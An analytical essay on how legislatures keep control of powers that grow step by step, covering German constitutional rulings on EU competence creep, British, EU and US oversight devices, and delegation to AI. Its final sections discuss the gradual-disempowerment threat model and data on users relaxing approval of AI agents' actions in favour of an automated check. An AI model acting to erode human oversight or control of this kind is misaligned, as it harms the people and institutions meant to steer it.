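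In *Quo vadis Democratic Control*, Paulus (2002) counted the ruling as one of two severe blows to parliamentary control in a single month. The other came from Chancellor Gerhard Schröder, who tied the vote on sending troops to Afghanistan to a vote of confidence in his government. Coalition members who opposed the deployment could not vote against it without also voting against their own chancellor. This weakens the court's answer, since the vote on deployments was the strongest safeguard it had named.

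The ruling also shows how one step can prepare the next. The court observed that the 1999 concept generalised procedures NATO had developed since 1994, and cited NATO's earlier adaptations as a sign that the treaty was open to development. In 2007 the Bundestag approved German participation in a wider mandate in Afghanistan. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Headnote to the Judgment of the Second Senate of 3 July 2007* (2007) records that another challenge to NATO's evolution failed.

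### A high threshold, from a dispute over one job

The court set today's threshold for ultra vires review in *Honeywell* (July 2010). German law had allowed employers to hire workers aged 52 or over on fixed-term contracts without giving a reason. In *Mangold* (2005), the EU's Court of Justice held that this was age discrimination, although Germany's deadline for implementing the relevant directive had not yet passed. The ruling relied partly on an unwritten general principle of EU law. German labour judges followed *Mangold* and ruled for a worker whom Honeywell had hired on such a contract. Honeywell complained that the EU judges had exceeded their powers by inventing the principle.

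The Federal Constitutional Court dismissed the complaint. It held that an EU act is ultra vires only if the breach is manifest and leads to a structurally significant shift of powers away from the member states. The Court of Justice must first have a chance to rule on the question, and the German judges must allow it some margin for error. Judge Herbert Landau, who had also sat in the Lisbon case, dissented because he thought a manifest breach should be enough. His objection matters when powers grow gradually, because a single ruling on fixed-term contracts, even a plainly wrong one, will hardly ever shift the overall balance of powers enough to meet the second condition.

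### The central bank cases

In September 2012, during the euro crisis, the European Central Bank (ECB) announced Outright Monetary Transactions (OMT). It said it was ready to buy the government bonds of euro states that were in a rescue programme, with no limit fixed in advance. The announcement calmed the markets, and the ECB never bought a bond under the scheme. The complainants, again including Gauweiler, argued that OMT was economic policy, which the treaties leave mainly to the states.

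In 2014 the German court referred a question to the Court of Justice for the first time. The EU judges upheld OMT but required safeguards, such as a limit on the volume of purchases. In June 2016 the German judges accepted this, provided that the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, took part only within those limits. They also said that the government and the Bundestag had a duty to monitor any use of OMT closely. If an EU institution manifestly exceeded its powers, the government and the Bundestag had to either seek a treaty change to authorise the act, or work for its repeal and limit its effects in Germany. They had wide discretion over how to do this.

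The German court has found only once, on 5 May 2020, that EU institutions exceeded their powers. The case concerned the Public Sector Purchase Programme (PSPP), under which the ECB and the national central banks had bought more than €2 trillion of public-sector bonds since March 2015 to raise inflation. The Court of Justice had upheld the programme in 2018, but the German court held, by seven votes to one, that this judgment was so poorly reasoned that it was itself ultra vires. In the German court's view, proportionality required the ECB to show that it had weighed its monetary aim against the effects on savings, house prices and public debt. The ECB had not shown this, and the Court of Justice had not made it do so. The judges feared that without this check the ECB could extend its powers step by step into economic policy.

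The court also held that the government and the Bundestag had violated the complainants' rights by failing to act. It gave the ECB three months to show that the programme was proportionate, or the Bundesbank would have to stop taking part. The ECB's Governing Council discussed the question in June, and the Bundesbank passed documents to the government and parliament. On 2 July the Bundestag accepted the ECB's explanation by adopting a motion from the governing parties, together with the Free Democrats and the Greens. The Bundesbank continued to take part, and in 2021 the court rejected applications to enforce its judgment. A duty to monitor ought to produce roughly this kind of parliamentary review of the ECB's reasons, but the review took a court order and came five years after the purchases began.

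The Commission opened infringement proceedings against Germany in June 2021 and closed them that December. The German government had declared that only the Court of Justice can review the legality of EU acts, and had promised to use every means available to prevent another ultra vires finding. That promise is in some tension with a duty to watch for ultra vires acts. The government could meet both by objecting early in Brussels, before a case reaches Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, but the promise did not require this.

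### Treaty committees and joint debt

CETA, the EU's trade agreement with Canada, raised a problem much closer to that of the passerelles. It creates a Joint Committee, headed by Canada's trade minister and the EU's trade commissioner, which can amend some annexes and issue binding interpretations after approval. If the Council decides the Union's position by majority, other governments can outvote Germany's, and no parliament has to consent.

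In October 2016, shortly before CETA was signed, the court refused to stop the German government from agreeing to it but set three conditions. Provisional application had to be limited to fields that clearly belonged to the Union, and Germany had to be able to end it unilaterally. Decisions of the Joint Committee also needed a sufficient democratic basis, which the judges suggested a unanimous position in the Council could provide. In its main ruling of February 2022, the court rejected the challenges to provisional application. It did not have to decide whether the committees would satisfy the Basic Law once the whole agreement was in force. The court had obtained its concessions in 2016, while Germany could still refuse to sign.

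The case on NextGenerationEU, the pandemic recovery fund, concerned a step that parliament had approved. In December 2020 governments authorised the Commission to borrow up to €750 billion in 2018 prices, to spend a little over half of it and lend the rest. The Bundestag passed the required statute in March 2021. The complainants argued that the treaties do not let the Union pay for spending with debt. In December 2022 the court found no manifest breach, although it had doubts. It relied on the limits governments had set, which capped the amount, restricted the period and tied the money to the pandemic.

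Judge Peter Müller dissented, writing in a passage quoted by Knecht that the ruling "signals a retreat from the substance of ultra vires review". The majority treated the borrowing as an exception, but Müller feared that it would become a model and permanently change how the Union finances itself. The Union has since used large joint borrowing under Article 122 again, to fund the SAFE defence loans. This only partly supports Müller, because states must repay their SAFE loans, whereas the Union repays the money it spent from the recovery fund out of its own budget. Still, the Union has now used Article 122, an emergency provision, for two large borrowing programmes in under five years, and the second had nothing to do with the pandemic.

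### A duty to help the Union work?

In February 2024 the court used the responsibility for integration for a different purpose. It had twice struck down German thresholds for European elections, 5% in 2011 and 3% in 2014, because they deprived small parties of seats without a compelling reason. The Union then adopted a rule requiring larger member states to set a threshold of at least 2%. Die Partei, a small satirical party, challenged Germany's approval of the rule. The court unanimously dismissed the case as inadmissible because the treaties expressly allow the Union to harmonise electoral law and the party had not shown a possible breach of constitutional identity.

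Knecht is more interested in the reasoning. The court held that the member states are jointly responsible for keeping the European Parliament able to function, and that for Germany this duty also follows from the responsibility for integration. Until then, the Second Senate, the half of the court that decides most EU cases, had used the concept to limit integration. In 2011 only two dissenting judges, Udo Di Fabio and Rudolf Mellinghoff, had read it as a duty to support the Union's institutions. The 2024 ruling also accepted the treaty's description of the European Parliament as representing the Union's citizens, a description the Lisbon judgment had disputed.

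Knecht argues that this is a real change of view, since the court could have dismissed the case without it, but he is cautious about how far it goes. The judges did not explain the change, and the tests for ultra vires and identity review have not changed. The court may also have wanted to avoid another conflict after the criticism of its PSPP judgment, especially as 25 of the 27 states had approved the threshold. Two of the more pro-integration judges, Doris König and Ulrich Maidowski, left the court in 2025.

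If the new view lasts, it affects paragraph 264, which compares the Union's powers with its democratic legitimacy. A court that attributes more legitimacy to the European Parliament will accept more Union powers before it finds a mismatch. A government could also cite the duty of support when it asks the Bundestag to give up a veto that the government blames for paralysing the Council. The Responsibility for Integration Act would still require the Bundestag to vote.

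### The rulings of 2025 and 2026

The *Egenberger* case began when a Protestant charity turned down a job applicant who belonged to no church. In 2018 the Court of Justice held that national courts must check whether a job really requires church membership, and the Federal Labour Court awarded the applicant compensation. The charity complained that the EU ruling exceeded the EU's powers (ultra vires) and violated Germany's constitutional identity. The Federal Constitutional Court made its order on 29 September 2025 and published it on 23 October, according to the Bundestag's *Der Egenberger-Beschluss des BVerfG vom 29. September 2025* (2025). It found partly for the charity, faulting the German labour judges but leaving the EU ruling intact.

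A Verfassungsblog article praises the court for defusing the complaint in this way. Another explains that where EU law leaves the states some discretion, the court can now insist on German fundamental rights without ultra vires or identity review. This makes open conflict less likely in cases about rights, but helps little in disputes over whether the Union has a power at all.

In November 2026 the court dismissed two challenges to the ECB's Pandemic Emergency Purchase Programme (PEPP), another bond-buying scheme, as Bentzien (2026) reported on 12 November in *BVerfG verwirft Verfahren gegen PEPP-Programm der EZB*. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Inadmissible challenges to the Pandemic Emergency Purchase Programme (PEPP)* (2026) explains that anyone who alleges an ultra vires act must address the reasoned position of the government and the Bundestag on the limits of the Union's powers.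 That position is an important factor if the government and the Bundestag have examined the substance of the measure, including whether it might breach those limits. The complainants had not addressed it sufficiently.

This gives the Bundestag a reason to monitor seriously, because the court now gives weight to a careful examination. But complainants, who usually sue because the majority in parliament did not object, must now rebut that majority's reasons before the court will hear them. The arrangement works only if the court checks that the examination was more than a formality.

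### The danger of judges overruling the Union

Many EU lawyers worry more that national judges review EU acts at all than that the review is weak. EU law is supposed to apply in the same way in 27 countries, and it can't if each constitutional court can declare parts of it inapplicable. After the German PSPP judgment, the Court of Justice stated that only it can rule that an act of an EU institution is contrary to EU law. Knecht notes that the Hungarian government and Poland's then ruling party, PiS, welcomed the German judgment. In October 2021 Poland's Constitutional Tribunal declared parts of the EU treaties incompatible with the Polish constitution.

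The German court defends its power of review in paragraph 240 of the Lisbon judgment, arguing that the basic constitutional structures of the member states cannot be protected in any other way. It also restrains itself by hearing the Court of Justice first and tolerating ordinary mistakes. But these limits bind only the German court, so judges elsewhere can adopt the power without them, and a court that wants a conflict can get around a word like "manifest".

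Critics of the PSPP judgment add that the judges replaced the Court of Justice's assessment of proportionality with their own. This is a serious objection to a doctrine meant to protect elected politicians' responsibility, because voters cannot remove constitutional judges either. The remedy was less open to this objection than the reasoning. The court demanded an explanation from the ECB and left the government and the Bundestag to judge it, rather than deciding for itself whether the bond purchases were worth their side effects.

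### Can courts catch gradual growth?

Suppose the Union extends its powers in ten steps, each too small to be a structurally significant shift. If the judges assess each step alone, all ten pass, although together, as a single measure, they would have failed. Earlier steps can also help justify later ones, as in the NATO case, where past adaptations counted as evidence that the treaty was flexible.

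Delay adds to the problem.

| Measure | Began | German ruling | Time between | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Mangold* judgment | November 2005 | July 2010 | 4 years 8 months | Not ultra vires |
| OMT | September 2012 | June 2016 | 3 years 9 months | Not ultra vires, with conditions |
| PSPP | March 2015 | May 2020 | 5 years 2 months | Ultra vires |
| CETA (from signature) | October 2016 | February 2022 | 5 years 4 months | Challenges rejected |
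| PEPP | March 2020 | November 2026 | 6 years 8 months | Inadmissible |
| NextGenerationEU | December 2020 | December 2022 | 2 years | Not ultra vires |

The average is about four and a half years. By then, companies and governments usually rely on the measure, so it is hard to undo. The ECB had stopped adding to its PEPP holdings in March 2022, more than four years before the court dismissed the challenges.

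The court could also consider where the Union would stand after the latest step. Nothing in the *Honeywell* test prevents this, and the fear of gradual expansion was part of the court's reasoning on the PSPP. The court comes closest to assessing the combined effect of successive steps when it reviews public money. Paragraph 256 of the Lisbon judgment requires the Bundestag to keep overall responsibility for revenue and spending, so the total of Germany's commitments matters as well as the latest one. In September 2012 the court let Germany join the European Stability Mechanism only if its liability could not rise above about €190 billion without the consent of Germany's representative. Liabilities can be added up because they are measured in euros, but there is no similar unit for the power to regulate companies or impose sanctions.

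The judges have been much stricter about how parliament votes. In February 2020 they struck down Germany's approval of the Unified Patent Court, a common court for European patents, because it needed the votes of two thirds of all Bundestag members and only about 35 were present. Three judges dissented, warning that such complaints could "significantly delay further steps towards deeper integration", as Knecht reports. The Bundestag passed the law again that November with the necessary majority. The court could enforce this rule by counting votes, without deciding how far European powers had grown.

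## What other legal devices keep a legislature in control of a growing delegation?

Like the German rules, most other devices for controlling a delegation work through procedure, using compulsory votes, rights to object or expiry dates. They differ most in what happens if the legislature does nothing. Under Germany's 2009 Act, inaction usually means Germany votes no in Brussels, while under several other devices the delegation continues.

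| Device | Trigger | If the legislature does nothing | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK European Union Act 2011 | A minister wants to support a listed EU decision | The minister may not support it | Several approval Acts, no known refusal, no referendum |
| EU delegated acts, as in the AI Act | The Commission adopts an act; the power comes up for renewal every five years | The act takes effect and the power continues | Objections are rare |
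| US National Emergencies Act, since *Chadha* | The president declares or renews an emergency | The emergency continues | More than 40 emergencies in force, one ended by Congress |
| German essential-matters doctrine | The executive acts on an essential matter | The executive has no authority to act | Courts decide case by case |

### Britain's compulsory votes and referendums

The UK's *European Union Act 2011* was the closest parallel to the German statute. It barred ministers from supporting most uses of the passerelles and the flexibility clause until Parliament had approved the draft in an Act. Ministers could not avoid this requirement by staying silent in Brussels, because section 1(7) treated letting a decision pass by consensus or unanimity as support.

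Britain ranked the clauses by political weight rather than by predictability, as Germany does. Giving up the veto in foreign policy required an Act and a national referendum in Britain, while a resolution is enough in Germany. Britain set the same requirements for using the special passerelles for social policy, the environment and the multiannual budget, and for joining the euro or the European Public Prosecutor's Office. The British ranking is easier to defend to voters, who presumably care more about what they are losing than about how specifically a treaty described it.

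Measures under Article 352, the flexibility clause, normally required an Act of Parliament, but there were two exceptions. In urgent cases, a motion in each House was enough. An Act was also unnecessary if a minister laid a statement before Parliament that the draft only repeated, prolonged, consolidated or repealed an earlier measure under the clause, or extended one to another country. This second exception would probably have covered the Pericles seminars about forged banknotes, for which Germany needed a statute. Under section 8(7), ministers could not use a statement to repeat or prolong a measure that Parliament had approved by the urgent route, so a government could not rush a measure through as urgent and then keep prolonging it by statement.

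In practice, Parliament approved much the same measures as the Bundestag. The European Union (Approval of Treaty Amendment Decision) Act 2012 approved the treaty change for the euro rescue fund. It received royal assent on 31 October 2012, 19 months after the European Council's decision (Foreign and Commonwealth Office, explanatory notes). A second Act, the European Union (Approvals) Act 2013, covered drafts under Article 352 and the number of European Commissioners (TSO, 2013). A third, in January 2014, dealt with the Union's archives in Florence and the "Europe for Citizens" programme (House of Commons Library). No approval bill appears to have failed, and no referendum took place under the European Union Act 2011. The 2016 vote on leaving the Union was held under a separate statute.

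The British Act had the same gap as the German one, since it covered only the treaty clauses it named. A minister could support a bold use of Article 114 or Article 122 without asking Parliament. The British Act was also an ordinary statute that a later majority could repeal, and Parliament did so through the European Union (Withdrawal) Act 2018. A German majority could amend the Responsibility for Integration Act, but it could not lawfully abolish the approval requirements that the Federal Constitutional Court derived from the Basic Law.

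### Delegated acts and the EU's AI Act

Inside the Union, Article 290 TFEU lets the European Parliament and the Council delegate to the Commission the power to supplement or amend "non-essential elements" of a law. The law must define the objectives, content, scope and duration of the power, and the legislature must decide the essential elements itself. The Court of Justice enforced a similar limit in 2012, when it annulled rules on border surveillance at sea. The rules gave border guards powers over ships and the people on board, which involved political choices and serious interference with fundamental rights, so the legislature had to decide on them.

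The AI Act, the Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, contains many such delegations. For example, the Commission can change the list of uses that count as high-risk and the thresholds that decide which general-purpose models fall under stricter rules. Under Article 97, Parliament or the Council can object to a delegated act within three months, and either can extend that period by another three. Either can also revoke a power at any time, although acts already in force remain valid. Each power lasts five years and is automatically renewed for another five unless Parliament or the Council opposes the renewal at least three months before the period ends.

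In all three cases, the Commission gets its way if no one objects. Parliament also needs a majority of all its members to object, so a member who stays away helps the Commission. In July 2022, for instance, an objection to a delegated act that classed some gas and nuclear projects as sustainable investments received 278 votes but needed 353. Successful objections are rare, though the Council did block an act on communication standards for connected cars in 2019.

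Tacit renewal treats silence as consent, which the Federal Constitutional Court ruled out for the passerelles. That ruling does not apply to Article 97, which changes no treaty. The tacit rule is also reasonable to defend, because the legislature has already voted for the power and renewal does not enlarge it. If renewal required a vote, a deadlock between Parliament and the Council could freeze the list of high-risk uses while the technology changed.

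The five-year limit adds little, because Parliament and the Council can already revoke the power at any time, and the limit only lets each of them oppose its extension as well. The useful part is the report on the delegation that the Commission must write nine months before each period ends. The deadline for opposing an extension also comes at a bad time. The first period began on 1 August 2024, so the deadline falls around the end of April 2029, a few weeks before the next European election. Parliament's term is also five years, so the same clash will recur in 2034.

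The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) has already enlarged the delegation to the Commission. It was the first substantive amendment of the AI Act, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It requires the Commission to specify, by August 2027, where manufacturers of certain products can skip some of the duties for high-risk systems because other EU law protects people equally well. The recitals describe this as a matter of non-essential elements, which is debatable because the duties include risk management, data quality and human oversight, all central to the law. But the amendment forbids the Commission to lower the overall level of protection.

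Unlike with competence creep, Parliament and the Council voted explicitly on this step. However, the new power has its own five-year period, which began on 27 July 2026 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Chapter XI*). The old and new powers therefore come up for renewal two years apart, and no renewal date prompts the legislature to consider them together. The same amendment also removed three of the Commission's powers to adopt implementing rules, partly because they were not strictly necessary. The legislature did review some of what it had delegated, but it did so because it was already amending the law.

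### What the US Supreme Court struck down

From the 1930s, the US Congress often delegated a power but kept the right to cancel its use. This right, called a legislative veto, did not require the president's signature, and some laws let one House exercise it alone. The Niskanen Center's *There's bipartisan consensus on reforming the national emergency system* describes how the veto worked for emergencies, war powers, arms sales and the withholding of money that Congress had approved. The executive told Congress what it wanted to do, though it sometimes acted first in urgent cases, and Congress could then stop it.

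The U.S. Supreme Court's *INS v. Chadha* (1983) ended the practice. Jagdish Chadha had stayed in the country after his student visa expired, and the immigration authorities suspended his deportation. In 1975 the House of Representatives overrode them with a resolution covering Chadha and five other people, passed without debate or a recorded vote. The Supreme Court held, by seven votes to two, that such a veto is an act of legislation, so it needs a majority in both Houses and must go to the president, who can refuse to sign.

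Teaching American History's *Immigration and Naturalization Service v. Chadha* contrasts Chief Justice Warren Burger's concern for the separation of powers with Justice Byron White's dissent, which argued that modern government needs more flexible checks. The House's careless treatment of Chadha supports Burger. But White was right about the balance of power, because the ruling left the executive with the delegated power and removed the control Congress had attached to it. Ballotpedia's *Immigration and Naturalization Service (INS) v. Chadha* records that the Court held the veto clause severable from the rest of the statute.

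The National Emergencies Act of 1976 shows the effect. According to the Project On Government Oversight's fact sheet *Reforming the National Emergencies Act*, the law had three safeguards. An emergency would lapse after a year unless renewed, both Houses together could end it without the president, and every six months Congress would consider whether to end it. After *Chadha*, Congress changed the second safeguard to a joint resolution, which the president can veto. Weitzman (2021), in *Back to Good*, points out that majorities in both Houses are no longer enough to take the powers back. A president can keep an emergency going with the support of only 34 of the 100 senators.

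In 2019 President Donald Trump declared an emergency to fund a border wall for which Congress had refused the money. Both Houses voted twice to end it, and Trump vetoed both resolutions. The House's first attempt to override a veto won a majority of 248 to 181 but fell 38 votes short of the required two thirds.

### Do expiry dates produce real review?

Congress has a poor record of controlling national emergencies. POGO counted more than 40 in force, the oldest from 1979, and found that Congress had effectively ended only one. Presidents of both parties routinely renewed the others without deliberation in Congress. Members may not have objected, since many of the emergencies support sanctions they favour, but the six-monthly review clearly failed. According to the text on govinfo, the law requires each House to meet and "consider a vote", but attaches no consequence if neither does.

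A majority can also disable a review it dislikes. According to the Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* (2025), the Act's fast-track procedures should let a simple majority reach a final vote. In March 2025 the House leadership wanted to avoid a vote on the emergency behind new tariffs on Canada and Mexico, so the House adopted a rule that the remaining days of that year's session would not count as calendar days for this purpose. As a result, the deadline for a vote never arrived.

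But these emergencies are a weak test of expiry dates in general, because the president, not Congress, renews them. Section 215 of the 2001 Patriot Act, which let the FBI demand business records, is a better test because it expired unless Congress extended it. Congress did so several times with few changes, while the government was using the section to collect the phone records of most Americans. Few members understood this until Edward Snowden revealed it in June 2013. At the next deadline, in 2015, supporters of an unchanged extension lacked the votes. The power lapsed briefly, and Congress renewed it only with a ban on bulk collection. In March 2020 the two Houses could not agree on another renewal, and the power expired.

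Here the deadline gave critics leverage they would not have had against a permanent law, but only once they knew what the executive was doing. The government even used the early renewals in its defence, arguing in court that Congress had approved the phone-records programme by extending the section. An appeals court rejected this argument in May 2015 because the programme had been secret. If it had been public, routine renewal might have strengthened the government's case.

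The Brennan Center wants to apply the stricter default to emergencies. Each would end after 30 days unless Congress approved it, and Congress would also have to approve each renewal. This would restore most of what Congress lost in *Chadha* without reviving the legislative veto, since the president would need a majority to continue an emergency, rather than the support of a third of one House. With more than 40 emergencies in force, Congress might well approve renewals in bulk, but members would at least have to vote for them.

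### Kalkar and the decisions parliament must take itself

German law has an older and broader rule for domestic delegation that does not depend on a list of clauses. Under the essential-matters doctrine (*Wesentlichkeitslehre*), parliament must itself make the essential decisions in fundamental areas of law, especially where they affect basic rights. The doctrine determines whether the executive needs a statute and how detailed that statute must be.

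*Reichweite der Wesentlichkeitslehre* (2015), by the Bundestag's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste), lists the criteria for deciding which matters are essential and must therefore be regulated by parliament. The most important is how deeply a measure cuts into basic rights. Others are the number of people affected, long-term effects and serious costs. In the court's view, political controversy does not make a matter essential, though some scholars disagree. Parliament must regulate expulsion from school, but it can leave the rules on when a pupil repeats a year to the executive. Sex education counted as essential, but the 1998 spelling reform did not. The service concludes that there is no clear dividing line.

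The leading case is the Federal Constitutional Court's *Kalkar Case 1* (1978). In 1972 the authorities issued the first partial permit for a fast breeder reactor at Kalkar, which would produce more fissile material than it consumed. A farmer who owned land within a mile of the site sued. The appeal court thought that a plutonium economy could have such grave consequences for citizens' freedom that parliament had to decide on breeders specifically, and it referred the question to the Constitutional Court.

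Germany's Federal Constitutional Court agreed that only parliament could decide whether the country should use nuclear power, because of the effects on citizens' freedom, equality and living conditions. But parliament had done so in the Atomic Energy Act and did not have to approve each type of reactor. The Act required precautions in line with existing scientific knowledge and technology, without fixing a standard. The court accepted this vague wording because rigid rules would soon become outdated, and the executive was better placed to keep adjusting the safety requirements.

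The judges also accepted that nobody knew whether breeders would prove useful or harmful. They held that in such uncertainty parliament and the government bear the political responsibility, and courts have no legal criteria for a better judgment. But if new and unforeseen developments call the basis of the original decision into question, the constitution may oblige parliament to re-examine it. This duty is the domestic counterpart of the continuing responsibility in the Lisbon judgment. It has no deadline, though, and the court largely let the political bodies judge when the danger was probable enough to require action.

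The weak point is the court's treatment of the first step. It saw no problem in parliament not yet having examined breeder technology, since Kalkar was a prototype and the decision on large-scale use would come in the 1990s at the earliest. That is true in law, but a prototype creates jobs, expertise and sunk costs that can make it harder to refuse large-scale use later, although they did not do so in this case. *Der Schnelle Brüter SNR 300 im Auf und Ab seiner Geschichte*, a history of the project, reports that builders finished the reactor in 1985 but could not obtain an operating licence because the party governing North Rhine-Westphalia had turned against nuclear power. The project ended in March 1991, stopped by the state government rather than by a new decision of the Bundestag.

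Parliament did reconsider nuclear power as a whole, without a court ordering it to. It decided on a phase-out in 2002, let the plants run longer in 2010 and reversed itself after the Fukushima accident in March 2011. Ruling on the operators' complaints, the Federal Constitutional Court (2016) largely upheld the faster phase-out but told the legislature to adopt new provisions by June 2018, because some operators deserved compensation. In 2021 the government agreed to pay four companies about €2.4 billion. Reopening a decision gets expensive once others have invested in reliance on it, which is a reason to set a review date before they invest.

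The doctrine can apply to a new use of power that no list of clauses covers, and in 2023 the court required legislatures to set the essential limits on automated police data analysis. But the court applies the doctrine, like ultra vires review, to one decision at a time, so a series of small steps can escape it.

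## Does delegation to AI grow in steps that escape legislative review?

Delegation to AI mostly grows in steps that legislatures do not review. They sometimes vote on whether an authority may use an AI system at all, but rarely on later changes that give the system more influence. The authority can make most of those changes itself, through a software setting, a contract or an internal instruction, and its supplier can make some without asking. In Germany, four state police forces bought data-analysis software before their parliaments had passed a law specifically allowing its use.

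### Six ways a delegation widens

Suppose a welfare office buys software that flags benefit claims for closer checking. At first, caseworkers read every file and treat a flag as a hint. When they run short of time, they check only the flagged claims and pay the rest. Eventually the office lets the software suspend payment on its own. The software's role has grown at each step, but the law mainly regulates the last one. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, and German administrative law allows a fully automated decision only where a legal provision permits it.

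In December 2023 the Court of Justice extended the EU rule somewhat, holding that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender relies on it heavily. The ruling covers some systems that are advisory only on paper, but someone first has to prove how heavily officials rely on them.

The office can widen the delegation in five other ways too.

| Change | Example | Review it normally triggers |
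|---|---|---|
| From advice to default to decision | Payment stops without a caseworker | A legal basis, but only for full automation |
| More kinds of case | Software for housing benefit also checks child benefit | A new law if the old one names the purpose; otherwise the office updates its own risk assessment |
| More linked data | The office adds tax or police records | A data protection assessment, and often a law if another authority collected the data |
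| Wider permissions for an AI agent | An agent that drafted letters may now send them | Internal IT approval |
| New model under the same contract | The supplier replaces the model in an update | Whatever tests the contract requires |
| Loss of staff who could do the work unaided | Experienced caseworkers retire and nobody replaces them | A budget vote on posts, which need not mention AI |

The EU's AI Act adds a check on new purposes and new models. A high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", meaning an unplanned change that affects its compliance with the Act or alters its intended purpose. But for most uses by public authorities, the supplier carries out this assessment itself, and no parliament takes part.

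The loss of staff is the hardest change to reverse. A parliament can withdraw its approval of the software at any time, but benefits would stop if no staff remained who could assess claims by hand.

### The argument for gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that many such handovers, each sensible on its own, could permanently deprive people of control over their institutions. They say governments, economies and cultures serve people tolerably well today because people steer them deliberately, for instance by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these systems need people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. States extended schooling and political rights partly because they needed skilled workers and motivated armies.

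If AI does the work, this need disappears, and voters have less leverage to back up their votes. The paper compares the result to oil states, which can neglect their citizens because they don't depend on taxing them. Police officers and soldiers can also refuse orders today, and automation would weaken that check.

Delegation to AI can grow without anyone planning it, because a ministry that automates works faster and more cheaply, and one that holds back falls behind. Nor can people count on one part of society to correct another. If the state taxes AI profits and distributes the money, for example, citizens come to depend on the state, which used to depend on them. Elections would continue, but politicians would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to draft them and what the existing law means.

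Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring human influence and requiring human oversight of critical decisions. But they expect limits on AI to serve mostly as stopgaps, because the more value people give up by keeping a limit, the more reason they have to get around it.

### Replies to the argument

*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the Alignment Forum, makes the main objection. It argues that convincing accounts of gradual disempowerment either need misaligned AI, which pursues aims people did not give it, or leave a few people in power rather than none. Owners of capital would still receive its income, and heads of government could ask a truthful AI what they were about to lose. Readers made similar points in the LessWrong discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*. One noted that shareholders today know little about what their companies do and still collect the profits,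 and asked for a concrete scenario in which every step is plausible and no human ends up in charge.

The objection is strong against the claim that all of humanity would lose control, but it gives parliaments little reassurance, because they would be no better off losing their influence to a few ministers and suppliers than to machines. The notes accept that states would have less reason to serve citizens whose labour had lost its value, and that power could concentrate among officials, executives and owners.

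The notes also argue that handing decisions to well-aligned AI could be good, since people are often selfish and incompetent. Much depends on whose wishes the AI follows. A system that does exactly what a ministry wants may decide cases better than officials did but also weaken parliament's control over the ministry.

A third reply is that the process is slow enough for people to respond as problems appear. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues on sociological grounds that the gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse, and so depict a society that slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Jedlička expects people to organise, resist and sometimes reverse the trend. That is plausible, but they have to notice the change while they can still undo it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also treats reversibility as the test,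 since dependence and temporary delegation do not amount to permanent disempowerment as long as people have realistic means of restoring their influence. By this test, whether parliament could still make the police stop using a system matters more than how often they use it.

### What government inventories count

The best figures on government use of AI come from the United States, where federal agencies must report their uses each year. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counts more than 3,600 uses in 2025, five times as many as in 2023 and 69% more than in 2024. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) reports growth of 105% from 2024 to 2025, from 1,757 uses to 3,611. The growth rates differ because the reports start from different 2024 totals. Brookings' figures imply about 2,130 uses that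 year, so it presumably worked from a fuller version of the 2024 list.

Part of the growth comes from better reporting. NASA alone listed 425 uses, up roughly 2,260% according to FedScoop, which implies about 18 the year before. NASA's increase makes up around a quarter of the total increase. GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025) avoids some of these problems by following the same 11 agencies. Their uses nearly doubled, from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024, and their uses of generative AI, which produces text or images, rose from 32 to 282.

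In 2024 agencies had to apply extra safeguards to systems that "control or significantly influence" outcomes affecting rights or safety. The Trump administration narrowed this to systems that serve as "the principal basis" for an outcome. Brookings could match just over 1,000 uses across the two years' inventories. Of those labelled in 2024 as needing the safeguards, 175 kept an equivalent label and 32 lost it, including nine law-enforcement uses at the Department of Justice. The 32 included systems that triage threats at FBI field offices. For more than half of the 32, the agency's reason was that the system was not the principal basis for a decision.

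An FBI office that uses software to rank threats may leave every decision to a human agent and still never look at the lowest-ranked threats. The new definition therefore exempts systems at the stage where people start to follow their advice by default. The executive made this change by memorandum, without a vote in Congress. Compliance is poor even for the systems still covered, since more than 85% of the high-impact uses in operation lack some of the required information about safeguards.

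None of these figures measures the power transferred to AI. An inventory counts a tool that summarises meetings and a tool that triages threats as one use each. It does not record how many decisions a system affects, how often officials depart from the system's output or whether the agency could manage without the system. The Defense Department does not have to list its individual uses.

### How much freedom users give software agents

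AI agents are systems that act through tools, for instance by running code or sending messages. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people supervise Claude Code, the company's programming agent. At the time, the agent asked for approval before each action by default, but users could switch to automatic approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval about 20% of the time, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%.

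Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic concludes that they had switched from approving each step to watching and stepping in. This is a reasonable reading, although users also commonly interrupted because the agent was slow. The longest stretches of uninterrupted work nearly doubled between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45. They did not jump when new models appeared, so users' trust seems to have grown somewhat independently of the technology.

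These users widened the delegation themselves, but in August 2026 Anthropic widened it for many of them. It announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that new sessions on most non-enterprise plans would no longer ask for approval of each action. Instead, an automated check reviews the actions and blocks risky ones. In October the company extended this default to most of its Claude apps. Business customers' administrators receive notice first, so in a public authority with such a contract, the decision would normally fall to the IT department.

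Anthropic had a good argument for the change. Users were approving 97% of requests, many of them probably by reflex. In an experiment, 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among routine ones. Only 13.6% refused it, while the automated check blocked 89% of such commands. The testers may have been less careful than usual because they weren't working on their own projects. But their refusal rate also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Real users rejected 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of its individual permission requests. People evidently exercise more control when they judge a whole plan than when they approve a long series of small steps.

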